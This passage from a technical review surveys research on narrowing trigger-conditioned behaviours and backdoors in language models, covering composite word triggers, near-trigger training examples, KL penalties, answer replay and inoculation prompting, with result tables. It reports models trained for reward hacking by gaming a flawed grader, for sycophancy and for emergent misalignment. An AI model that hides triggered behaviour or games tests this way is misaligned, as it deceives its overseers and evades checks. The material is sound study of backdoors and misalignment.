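They inserted the pairs into both positive and negative reviews. If "friends" and "cinema" had appeared only in reviews with one label, the pair would have predicted that label and become a trigger itself. The French model carries a similar risk. If every training message with "copper harbour" had a one-line English answer, the model might learn to give one-line answers whenever it saw those words. Non-activating examples therefore have to be normal in every respect, not just lack the conditional behaviour.

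The researchers made non-activating examples from 10% of the available reviews for each pair of trigger words, and activating examples from 10% of the reviews with the non-target label. If a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this gives six non-activating examples for each activating one. During this stage they updated only the embeddings of the three trigger words and froze the rest of the model. A review without any of those words doesn't use these embeddings, so the backdoor training could not change its classification, and the researchers didn't need examples of clean inputs.

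The table compares this method with the ordinary sentence trigger. The false-activation rate is the average over five fragments of the sentence.

| Dataset | Sentence trigger: triggered rate | Sentence trigger: false activations | Three words with non-activating examples: triggered rate | Three words with non-activating examples: false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 96.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% | 8.4% |
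| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 55.2% | 100.0% | 4.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.5% | 72.0% | 97.2% | 5.5% |
| Twitter posts | 100.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 8.9% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 10.3% |

False activations fell by 51 to 89 percentage points, while the activation rate on triggered inputs never fell by more than 1.4 points. Many of the remaining false activations are probably not due to the backdoor. Film reviews with the fragment containing "friends" were mislabelled 10.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the model without a backdoor. The corresponding rates were 6.3% and 6.7% for the "weekend" fragment, and 7.4% and 5.8% for the "cinema" fragment.

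These three fragments each contain one trigger word, whereas the non-activating examples all contained two. The model had generalised from the pairs to the single words, as the weighted-sum argument predicts. Tests with four trigger words gave similar results, with average false-activation rates between 4.1% and 10.9% and triggered rates of at least 95.5%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the non-activating examples, because the two methods also differ in whether the trigger is a fixed sentence or scattered words, and in whether training changes the whole model or only three embeddings. Either difference could account for part of the improvement.

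This training also did not narrow the trigger to a single sentence. Yang and colleagues tried three other sentences that contained the three words, such as "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend", and each activated the backdoor about 96% of the time. They consider this an advantage because they intended the set of words to be the trigger. If the intended trigger were the original sentence, these would be false activations on ordinary remarks. The model had learned to ignore the arrangement of the words because the activating examples placed them at random positions.

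Yang and colleagues also looked at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the classification. With the sentence trigger, attention spread over the whole sentence, and even a fragment of it attracted a large share. With the three-word trigger, attention concentrated on "friends" when all three words were present and followed an ordinary pattern when any was missing. They compare the other two words to catalysts. This looks more like a feature that detects the combination than a simple sum of each word's effect, but attention patterns alone cannot establish what caused the classification.

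In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) repeated the method on the Jigsaw comments and obtained a triggered rate of 99%. They then altered a random 30% of the content words in each comment to see whether this would disable the backdoor. Deleting one character from each chosen word lowered the rate to 34%, and substituting synonyms lowered it to 27%.

These figures are about what one would expect if changing any trigger word disabled the trigger. Assuming three trigger words, as in the original experiments, the chance that none is changed is 0.7³, or 34%. Synonyms therefore seem to have had little effect as triggers here, whereas the model that Raghuram and colleagues trained responded to "truthful" in place of "honest" nearly every time. This may be because training changed only the embeddings of the exact trigger words, so synonyms kept their ordinary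 embeddings even though no training example excluded them. A single typing error can also stop the trigger from working, since it changes the exact wording.

### Words in the wrong place

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* because they added different kinds of non-activating examples step by step. They used generative models with about 6 to 30 billion parameters, which are also old now but much closer to current models than BERT is.

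Their prompts contained an instruction that stated the task and an input to work on. In one task, the model had to name the emotion in a short message. The intended trigger was the word "instantly" in the instruction together with "frankly" in the input. When both appeared, the model was meant to answer "joy" whatever the message expressed.

The formula 2ⁿ − 2 gives too few wrong arrangements when the trigger also depends on where its words appear. With two words and two places, each word can be absent, in the instruction, or in the input, which gives 3² = 9 arrangements. Excluding the clean prompt and the correct trigger leaves seven. If n words can each appear in any one of m places, there are (m + 1)ⁿ − 2 wrong arrangements, so three words and three places give 62.

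The table shows results for LLaMA-7B when activating examples made up 10% of the original training data. Each set of non-activating examples was the same size as the activating set. The "single words" column shows results after adding examples with only "instantly" in the instruction or only "frankly" in the input. The "wrong places" column shows results after adding those examples plus ones with both words in the instruction, both in the input, or the two words swapped.

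| Instruction contains | Input contains | No near-trigger examples | Plus single words | Plus wrong places | Model without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instantly | frankly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| instantly | neither | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| neither | frankly | 100% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| both | neither | 95% | 44% | 1% | 3% |
| neither | both | 100% | 23% | 2% | 3% |
| frankly | instantly | 94% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
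| frankly | neither | 94% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| neither | instantly | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The first row includes messages whose correct label was already "joy", which the false-activation rates in the other rows exclude.

Without near-trigger examples, the model learned "frankly" alone as the trigger. Every arrangement that contained "frankly" activated the backdoor at least 94% of the time. The two that contained only "instantly" activated it about 2% of the time, similar to a model without a backdoor. This is the same shortcut as "copper" in the French example. A tester who tried only "instantly" would have missed the shortcut.

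Training on examples with only one of the two words removed that shortcut. The model now needed both words to activate, but it still activated 44% of the time when both were in the instruction and 23% when both were in the input. After training on the last three sets of examples, all seven false-activation rates were below 2%, and the model still activated 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The arrangements in the last two rows of the table never appeared in training, so the model had generalised to them from the others.

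It is less clear what the model learned about position. Huang and colleagues suggest in one place that the model "might falsely memorize the positions" of the trigger words, but elsewhere conclude that it is not very sensitive to position and may ignore it. Their results without near-trigger examples fit the second reading better, since "frankly" activated the behaviour in either position.

The single-word examples seem to have made position matter somewhat, although none of them put a word in the wrong place. The backdoor activated 100% of the time with both words correctly placed, 23 to 44% with one correctly placed, and 3% with the two swapped. The ranking was the same when activating examples made up 3% or 5% of the data. This pattern would arise if the model added a contribution from each word, with misplaced words contributing less. A developer who needs a word in a particular place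 should include non-activating examples with that word in other places, rather than rely on its fixed position in the activating examples.

The word that a model relied on also varied between models. When activating examples made up only 1% of the data, "frankly" alone in the input activated the behaviour in LLaMA-7B 17% of the time, and "instantly" alone in the instruction did so 0.1% of the time. The figures were 5% and 17% for LLaMA-13B, and 39% and 0.6% for LLaMA-30B. All three models are from the same family and were trained on non-activating examples of both words. A developer cannot assume that the fragment that wrongly activates one model will be the same in the next, so it is safer to include non-activating examples of every fragment.

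Huang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models that answer questions about pictures, using the word "perhaps" together with a red square in the centre of the picture as the trigger. The square alone almost never activated the backdoor, but the word alone did so more than 60% of the time in some cases. Raising the share of activating examples from 1% to 5%, and enlarging the non-activating sets in proportion, reduced false activations by the word alone from 22% to 6% in one of these models.

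### How many non-activating examples are enough

Huang and colleagues also varied the ratio α, the number of non-activating examples of each kind per activating example. For GPT-J-6B, with activating examples at 3% of the data, "instantly" alone activated the backdoor 35% of the time when α was 0.5 and 3% when α was 1. Larger ratios brought little further improvement and slightly lowered the triggered rate. This fits the calculation with λ, in which the weight has little effect once the model can tell the inputs apart.

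The total number of examples also mattered. At α = 1, raising the activating share for GPT-J-6B from 1% to 3% lowered the same false-activation rate from 33% to 3% and raised the triggered rate from 82% to 96%. Adding examples of both kinds reduced both errors, whereas changing only the ratio tends to reduce one error and increase the other.

Too few examples can also cause the opposite failure, in which the model doesn't activate when the trigger is present. LLaMA-30B's triggered rate was 97% when activating examples made up 3% of the data, 50% at 5%, and 100% at 10%. At 5%, all of its false-activation rates were below 1%. BLOOM-7B's triggered rate fell less, from 94% to 77%, between 3% and 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models had overlearned the non-activating examples and partly treated the trigger words as a reason not to activate. With five non-activating sets, there were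 five near-trigger examples for every activating one, which makes this error more likely in a model that has not yet learned to tell them apart.

This explanation is reasonable, but the irregular sequence suggests that chance also played a part. Huang and colleagues averaged three rounds of evaluation, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. They conclude that larger models need more examples, since LLaMA-7B reached stable results at 3%, LLaMA-13B at 5% and LLaMA-30B at 10%. Uneven results from three models are weak evidence that this holds in general.

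### Lookalikes

Lookalikes are harder to cover because they can't all be listed. "Quiet copper harbour" has six partial triggers and five wrong orders, but an indefinite number of synonyms, misspellings and related phrases. The developer can only train on a sample of these and hope that the model generalises to the rest.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained face-recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers, so that a model identified anyone wearing a certain bandana as one chosen volunteer. The bandana trigger worked about 98% of the time. They then photographed the volunteers wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time.

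To narrow the trigger, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled these pictures with the correct names and retrained the models. This "false positive training" greatly reduced false activations across the 26 accessories but did not end them. The improvement extended beyond bandanas, so training on a few lookalikes evidently helped to exclude a wider group of objects. Wenger and colleagues do not report how often the real trigger still worked in the retrained models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a more precise boundary and how much from a weaker backdoor.

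An experiment with a second trigger, a pair of sunglasses, showed that ordinary training data can contain lookalikes by chance. The 26 accessories activated this backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and of 15 other pairs of sunglasses only one ever did. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, so the models had already been trained on correctly labelled pictures of people in glasses. When the researchers trained new models without these three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

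Removing the three volunteers also reduced the number of people the models had to distinguish from ten to seven, which may have contributed to the change. But the effect on the other sunglasses, from almost none to all of them, is too large for that to be the only cause. Ordinary reviews containing "seriously" may have had the same effect in Raghuram and colleagues' experiment. Developers can therefore search the existing training data for each trigger word. A word that already appears in many normal examples needs fewer new ones, and the model is most likely to learn a word as a shortcut if it appears in none.

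Five bandanas may have been too few to remove every false activation, but images also differ from text. Headbands and scarves vary continuously in colour, size and position, so some will always closely resemble the trigger. Words come in discrete tokens, and the model can in principle treat two similar tokens quite differently. The bandana result therefore supports the general method, but it is not a good guide to how many lookalikes a text trigger requires.

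### Use in newer models

The detailed comparisons of non-activating examples used models released before 2024. Researchers have built models with conditional behaviour since then, but usually to test a detection method rather than to measure how narrow the trigger is.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of adapters for Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Each adapter makes the model refer to a particular topic when the message begins with a code that has the right first three digits. One adapter for Qwen3-8B brings up basketball after "Your SEP code is 432123" but should answer normally after "Your SEP code is 123456" or without a code. The wrong code is hard to tell from the right one because only the digits differ. In the paper's sample answers, the model responds correctly in all three cases.

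The adapters seem to have erred towards missed activations, and Goel and colleagues conclude that they "tend to under-trigger". The researchers had another model guess the hidden topic from an adapter's answers and scored the guesses on a five-point scale. Guesses based on 20 ordinary questions without the code scored only 1.38, so little of the topic leaked. With the code, one question about what the model had been trained on revealed the topic only partly, while 20 questions revealed it much better.

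The two-word example predicts this error when the boundary moves towards the trigger, but the error could have another cause. The adapters had a rank of only 1, and Lelle found that small adapters learn a backdoor less reliably. A question about training also gives a model less opportunity to mention basketball than an ordinary question does.

Triggers based on a situation rather than fixed words need a different kind of non-activating example. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses versions of Qwen2.5-7B for which about 5% of the training data met the trigger condition and an equal share were near misses. One of these models changes its answers on policy only if the user claims an official federal role and the same prompt meets a further condition. A prompt that meets only one of these conditions is like an incomplete trigger phrase, such as "copper harbour"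 without "quiet".

Unlike a word, a condition can be met to a degree. Another of these models responds to overt racism in the user's message, and its hidden behaviour becomes more likely as the racism gets stronger, so a mild or passing remark is usually not enough. Before writing near misses for a trigger like this, the developer must decide at what strength normal behaviour should end. If two examples of nearly equal strength had opposite responses, the model would have to learn a very abrupt change in behaviour between them, and inconsistent labels around the cutoff would teach it to respond some of the time.

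Non-activating examples can also affect inputs that the developer never meant to change. When Bouger and colleagues removed a German trigger, they also suppressed a French one, and their data included no activating examples to preserve the French response. In a narrowing run, the E_A term protects only the triggers that appear in it. If the French-answering model had a second legitimate trigger, the developer would need to keep activating examples of both while training on the fragments of one. Instead of writing normal answers for every such input, the developer can penalise any change from the original model's output probabilities.

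## Penalising change outside the trigger context

A trigger can be a whole context instead of a phrase. Suppose the developer wants French answers only under the system prompt "You are a guide to the port of Marseille." The model should then answer in English under any other system prompt or none, whatever the subject. A developer can write non-activating examples for the fragments of a three-word phrase, but not for all other contexts.

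Behaviour can spread between contexts that have little in common. OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors only under its Nerdy prompt, but they also began to appear in answers given without that prompt. Zhao and colleagues try to explain why some behaviours spread while others stay in the context where the model learned them, and propose a penalty that limits the spread.

### Distance from the default persona

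A persona is the character that a model presents in a given context. With no system prompt, a chat model usually presents a helpful assistant, which Zhao and colleagues call the default persona. They hypothesise that this persona influences answers in every context, and that a system prompt adds a local persona to it. If the persona in the training context is close to the default, training changes the default persona and the behaviour appears everywhere. If it is very different, training mainly changes the local persona.

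To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy), and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (reward hacking). They trained each base model separately on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant." and descriptions of an amnesiac, a merchant and a cyborg.

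Before this training, they measured how far each prompt moves the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt s and averaged its internal vector at the last input token. If μ(s) is this average and s₀ is the context without a system prompt, the distance is

d(s, s₀) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(s₀))

averaged over a band of middle layers. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

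Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, computed for each behaviour and then averaged over the four, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract says the correlation is with similarity to the default persona, but the results show it is with distance.) In a single dataset, correlations of this size would mean that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and about a third for Llama. Rank correlations, which ignore the size of the differences, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. The measure can therefore help a developer choose between contexts, but it can't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim it can.

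Activation patching gives some idea of the mechanism. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned Qwen models' activations at certain token positions with those from the model before fine-tuning. Patching the system prompt tended to remove more of the behaviour when the behaviour was narrow, while the fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn mattered more when it was broad. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on them will appear in every context.

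### How earlier training affects the spread

A system prompt's distance from the default persona might only correlate with how narrow a behaviour stays, without causing it. An odd prompt might be both far from the default persona and easy for the model to tell apart from other prompts, and the second property alone could keep the behaviour narrow. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to change the distance and see whether narrowness changed.

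They first trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then trained it again under a different prompt. The table shows the results when both stages taught the same behaviour, averaged over three second-stage prompts.

| Training | Goblins, second-stage prompt | Goblins, other contexts | Reward hacking, second-stage prompt | Reward hacking, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
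| second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

For goblins, the first stage lowered narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising because the first stage taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the second stage raised the rate of goblin mentions outside the trigger context by another 22 points, whereas it had almost no effect there on a model that had skipped the first stage. The reward-hacking figures are less informative because the first stage had already brought the reward-hacking rate outside the trigger context close to its final level.

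The stronger evidence comes from pairs of different behaviours, where the first stage did not teach the behaviour measured later. After the model was trained on goblins without a system prompt, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Goblin training also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona.

In the first stage of another experiment, the researchers trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a given system prompt as it would have without one. This stage taught no target behaviour. It brought the prompt closer to the default persona, and behaviours later trained under that prompt spread more broadly in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. The table gives the results for a "playful mentor" prompt based on OpenAI's Nerdy personality. The last row is a control in which the first stage used two unrelated prompts.

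| First stage | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| playful mentor made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| playful mentor made to match an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| echo made to match an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The control left the distance almost unchanged but moved the narrowness of sycophancy and reward hacking by 7 to 9 points, so smaller differences in this table mean little. The falls for sycophancy and reward hacking after matching the default are much larger. Goblins fit the hypothesis less well. Their narrowness was still 51.3 points when the distance had shrunk by 94%, so the model could evidently still distinguish the two contexts in some way that the distance does not measure.

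Training data can also carry a behaviour directly from one context to another. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model produces a rewarded quirk, its answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes the quirk more common. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the Nerdy personality. A developer who reuses answers from the trigger context as general training data would spread the behaviour even if the first round of training had confined it to that context.

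### Measuring change with KL divergence

If leakage comes from changes to the model's default behaviour, a trainer can try to hold that behaviour in place. This requires a measure of how much it has changed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

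Suppose the only two outcomes are a French answer and an English one. Without a system prompt, the original model answers in French 2% of the time. After careless training under the Marseille prompt, it does so 40% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained model from the original is

0.02 · log(0.02/0.40) + 0.98 · log(0.98/0.60) = −0.060 + 0.481 = 0.421

If training had raised the French rate only to 5%, the divergence would be 0.012.

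KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The calculation above is the forward KL divergence, which weights each outcome by its probability in the original model. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two models, so it weights each outcome by its probability in the trained model.

| French answers, original model | French answers, trained model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
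| 2% | 5% | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.421 | 0.904 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 0.510 | 3.011 |

Between the last two rows, the forward divergence rises only slightly, while the reverse divergence more than triples. Reverse KL therefore penalises a model heavily for doing something the original model almost never did.

### The penalty and answer replay

Zhao and colleagues add a forward KL term to the ordinary training loss and call the method persona-preserving regularization:

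L(θ) = −E[log f_θ(y | s_tr, x)] + E_x[D(f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x))]

Here f_θ is the model in training, f₀ is a frozen copy of the original, s_tr is the system prompt that should act as the trigger, and s_ref is a reference prompt. The left-hand term trains the behaviour under the trigger prompt. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the two models' answers under the reference prompt. The researchers ran the reference case without a system prompt, so the penalty directly covers only that context. Protection in other contexts depends on the persona they share with it.

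A cheaper version replays answers. The trainer collects the original model's responses under the reference prompt and adds them to the training data as ordinary examples. This approximates the same penalty, because the forward divergence can be split into two parts:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log P(i) − Σ P(i) log Q(i)

If P is the original model, training can't change the left-hand sum. The other part is the average loss on answers drawn from the original model, and replay estimates this average from a sample. A replayed answer is a non-activating example generated by the original model, so the developer doesn't have to decide what a normal answer looks like, and there is less risk that the examples teach a new habit.

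The researchers tested both versions with "You are a helpful assistant." as the trigger prompt. This is a hard case because the prompt is very close to the default persona. They evaluated each model under that prompt and more than a dozen others.

| Model and method | Goblins, trigger prompt | Goblins, other contexts | Reward hacking, trigger prompt | Reward hacking, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
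| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, forward KL | 61.0% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, forward KL | 64.0% | 6.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Both methods sharply reduced the behaviour in other contexts and left it about as common or more common under the trigger prompt. Replay did as well as the exact penalty, so a trainer who can't obtain the original model's full output probabilities can use replay instead. The reduction was less complete for reward hacking in Llama, which still occurred about a quarter of the time in other contexts.

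A penalty in one context reduced the behaviour in many others, which is good evidence that the contexts share some component. That component may not be a persona in any rich sense, because the fixed tokens at the start of the assistant's turn could connect the contexts without representing a character.

### Four backdoor triggers

The same penalty also made deliberate backdoors more specific. Zhao and colleagues trained four models on the same conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a different trigger in the system prompt. One of these was the session-number model. Misaligned answers to their general test questions are examples of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

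| Trigger | Triggered rate, no penalty | Other contexts, no penalty | Triggered rate, forward KL | Other contexts, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| a date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| a homunculus persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| a session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

The rate in other contexts fell from between 28% and 49% to between 2% and 5%. The triggered rate rose by 12 points for the session number, fell by 6 for the persona, and barely changed for the other two. Its average rose from 61.4% to 62.7%. The paper gives no ranges for these figures, so the individual rises and falls may only reflect differences between training runs.

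Without the penalty, the persona was the narrowest trigger, even though a random code is just as unlikely to turn up by accident. This fits the persona hypothesis. A code or session number is a rare string, but it gives the model no reason to act like a different character, so training under it probably changes the default persona. However, the paper doesn't report the distances for these four triggers, and one example of each kind is weak evidence.

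The "other contexts" were five system prompt conditions: no system prompt, a generic assistant prompt and three personas. The penalty acted directly on the first, so only the other four were new. None of the five resembled the trigger. For example, a model whose trigger was the session number 849172 was never given the number 849173, the same number in the user's message, or a different sentence about sessions. The experiment therefore measured false activations on clean contexts, but not accuracy on prompts close to the trigger.

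### When the penalty removes the behaviour altogether

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks to correct solutions and to any answer that defined its own test function and made sure it passed. They trained the model under a system prompt that described an expert programmer, and again applied the penalty without a system prompt. This time the penalty used reverse KL, computed on answers that the model being trained had written.

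They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same training with a standard KL penalty in the training context itself, and inoculation prompting, which is training under a prompt that openly describes the exploit. Accuracy in the table is the mean over four test prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Reward hacking, programmer prompt | Reward hacking, three other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
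| untrained model | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |
| no penalty | 44.0% | 49.8% | 41.8–54.7% |
| KL penalty in the training context | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3–45.1% |
| KL penalty without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader about half the time, including under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. Penalising change in the training context stopped this, but it also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. Applying the penalty without a system prompt stopped the exploit and kept the improvement. The result for accuracy is much less certain than the result for hacking, because the accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs for each method, which reached about 6 points in some cells.

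The exploit disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model tries, so the model must first find the exploit by chance. In supervised fine-tuning, every activating example demonstrates the behaviour, so the model learns it under the trigger regardless of the penalty elsewhere.

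The training run sampled 16 answers per problem. If each answer had a 1% chance of containing the exploit, about 15% of these groups would include it. If the chance were 0.01%, only 0.16% would. A penalty that makes the exploit slightly rarer in every context can therefore stop the model from finding it often enough to learn it. The paper offers this only as a hypothesis, but it matters to anyone who wants to narrow a behaviour rather than remove it. If the Marseille model had to learn French from rewards alone, the same penalty might leave it answering in English under every prompt. The developer would probably have to demonstrate French answers under the trigger prompt first.

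### Penalising change on the training data

Earlier work had applied the penalty to the training data themselves. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour without becoming misaligned on general questions. Their loss was

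L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

with the divergence between the trained and original models computed on the same examples that taught the behaviour. They compared this with inoculation prompting and with several ways of mixing in harmless examples, which made up 5% as many examples as the task data. In one version, the original model had written the harmless answers, so it amounts to answer replay. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

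| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| replay of the original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% |
| selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty cut the broad misalignment by about nine tenths, but it also cut the intended behaviour nearly in half. Replay reduced the misalignment almost as much without a comparable loss of the intended behaviour. The two formulas would lead us to expect this difference. On the training data, the task loss rewards a change in the answers and the penalty punishes the same change, so lowering one term raises the other. Under a separate reference prompt, the two terms apply to different inputs, so both can be small.

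A harmless task showed the conflict more clearly. Kaczér and colleagues taught models to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had exchanged meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with exchanged operators, and every other method did about as well except the KL penalty, which kept accuracy at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm when models learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the damage depends on how far the target answers are from those the original model would give.

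Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also used a KL penalty to keep misalignment from spreading. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo's team found general misalignment to be a more stable solution than narrow misalignment, and one that takes a smaller change to the weights. The penalty could confine the misalignment to its domain, but it spread again after a little further training without the penalty. If the same is true of system prompts, a developer would have to keep the penalty in every later round of training. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

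### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting limits the spread of a behaviour without a penalty. During training, the trainer adds a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, then removes the prompt afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish.", the model later answered ordinary questions in English and often in capitals. When the examples began with "You always capitalize your responses.", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

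Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The loss has a smaller slope when the answer is already likely. If a neutral prompt gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the slope with respect to that answer's score is 0.99. If the inoculation prompt already raises the probability to 95%, the slope is 0.05, and the initial push on the weights is about a twentieth as strong.

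Two further results support this account. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which elicit a behaviour more strongly before training are better at containing it. Tan and colleagues taught a model to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it does not mention language. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with "You are Alice." and capital letters.

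This explanation differs from distance to the default persona, but both predict that meaningless strings will contain the behaviour poorly. An arbitrary trigger string did not work as an inoculation in Tan and colleagues' experiments, and the deployment code and session number leaked heavily in the backdoor test. The homunculus persona is far from a helpful assistant but does not ask for bad financial advice, so only the persona hypothesis predicts that it should contain the behaviour. It did so in part, with a narrowness of 39 points against 8 to 21 for the other three triggers. Both mechanisms may be at work.

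This suggests that a developer who wants a narrow trigger should choose a system prompt that already includes an instruction to produce the behaviour. For example, the prompt "You are a guide to the port of Marseille. Answer in French." should leak less than its first sentence alone. However, because the instruction is explicit, the model needs little training to obey it, and a tester can't easily tell a learned trigger from ordinary instruction following.

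### Contexts that resemble the trigger

Inoculation prompting has produced the clearest evidence about contexts close to a trigger, because researchers have tried many variations of the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. Nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back, even though it means the opposite of the training prompt.

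Unsafe behaviour can still appear without the trigger when the trigger is an invented word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which ties unsafe behaviour to a specially trained token, reports that all three of its new test prompts raised misalignment although none contained the token. Telling the model not to follow the token's instruction often had the same effect as using the token.

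Answer replay may have a similar gap, protecting ordinary conversation but not conversation that looks like code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with answers that GPT-4.1 had written to ordinary questions. For the GPT-4.1 models they trained, this was a replay of the original model's own behaviour. When code made up 20% of the data, these models gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of general questions, but the rate was 31.2% when a system prompt asked for the answers as a Python string.

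This experiment does not directly test the method Zhao and colleagues propose, because it had no fixed trigger prompt and Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties. But it makes the lack of near-trigger tests a serious omission. An average over many unrelated contexts would hardly reveal the problem. In the goblin experiment with Qwen, the average rate over about 17 other contexts was 4.5% with the penalty. One context leaking completely, at 61%, would have added only 3.6 points to that average.

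Similarity in wording to the training prompt is a poor guide to which contexts will elicit the trained behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on several kinds of bad advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. The researchers then tried a range of other prompts and compared two predictors of the misalignment rate: the similarity of each prompt's text to the training prompt, and the similarity of the model's internal state to its average state on the training examples.

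| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation, internal state | Rank correlation, text |
|---|---|---|
| misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Similar text did not help with capital letters, where the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses." A prompt that forbids capitals shares most of its words with one that demands them, and a request to write an announcement may suggest capitals even though it shares almost no words with such a prompt.

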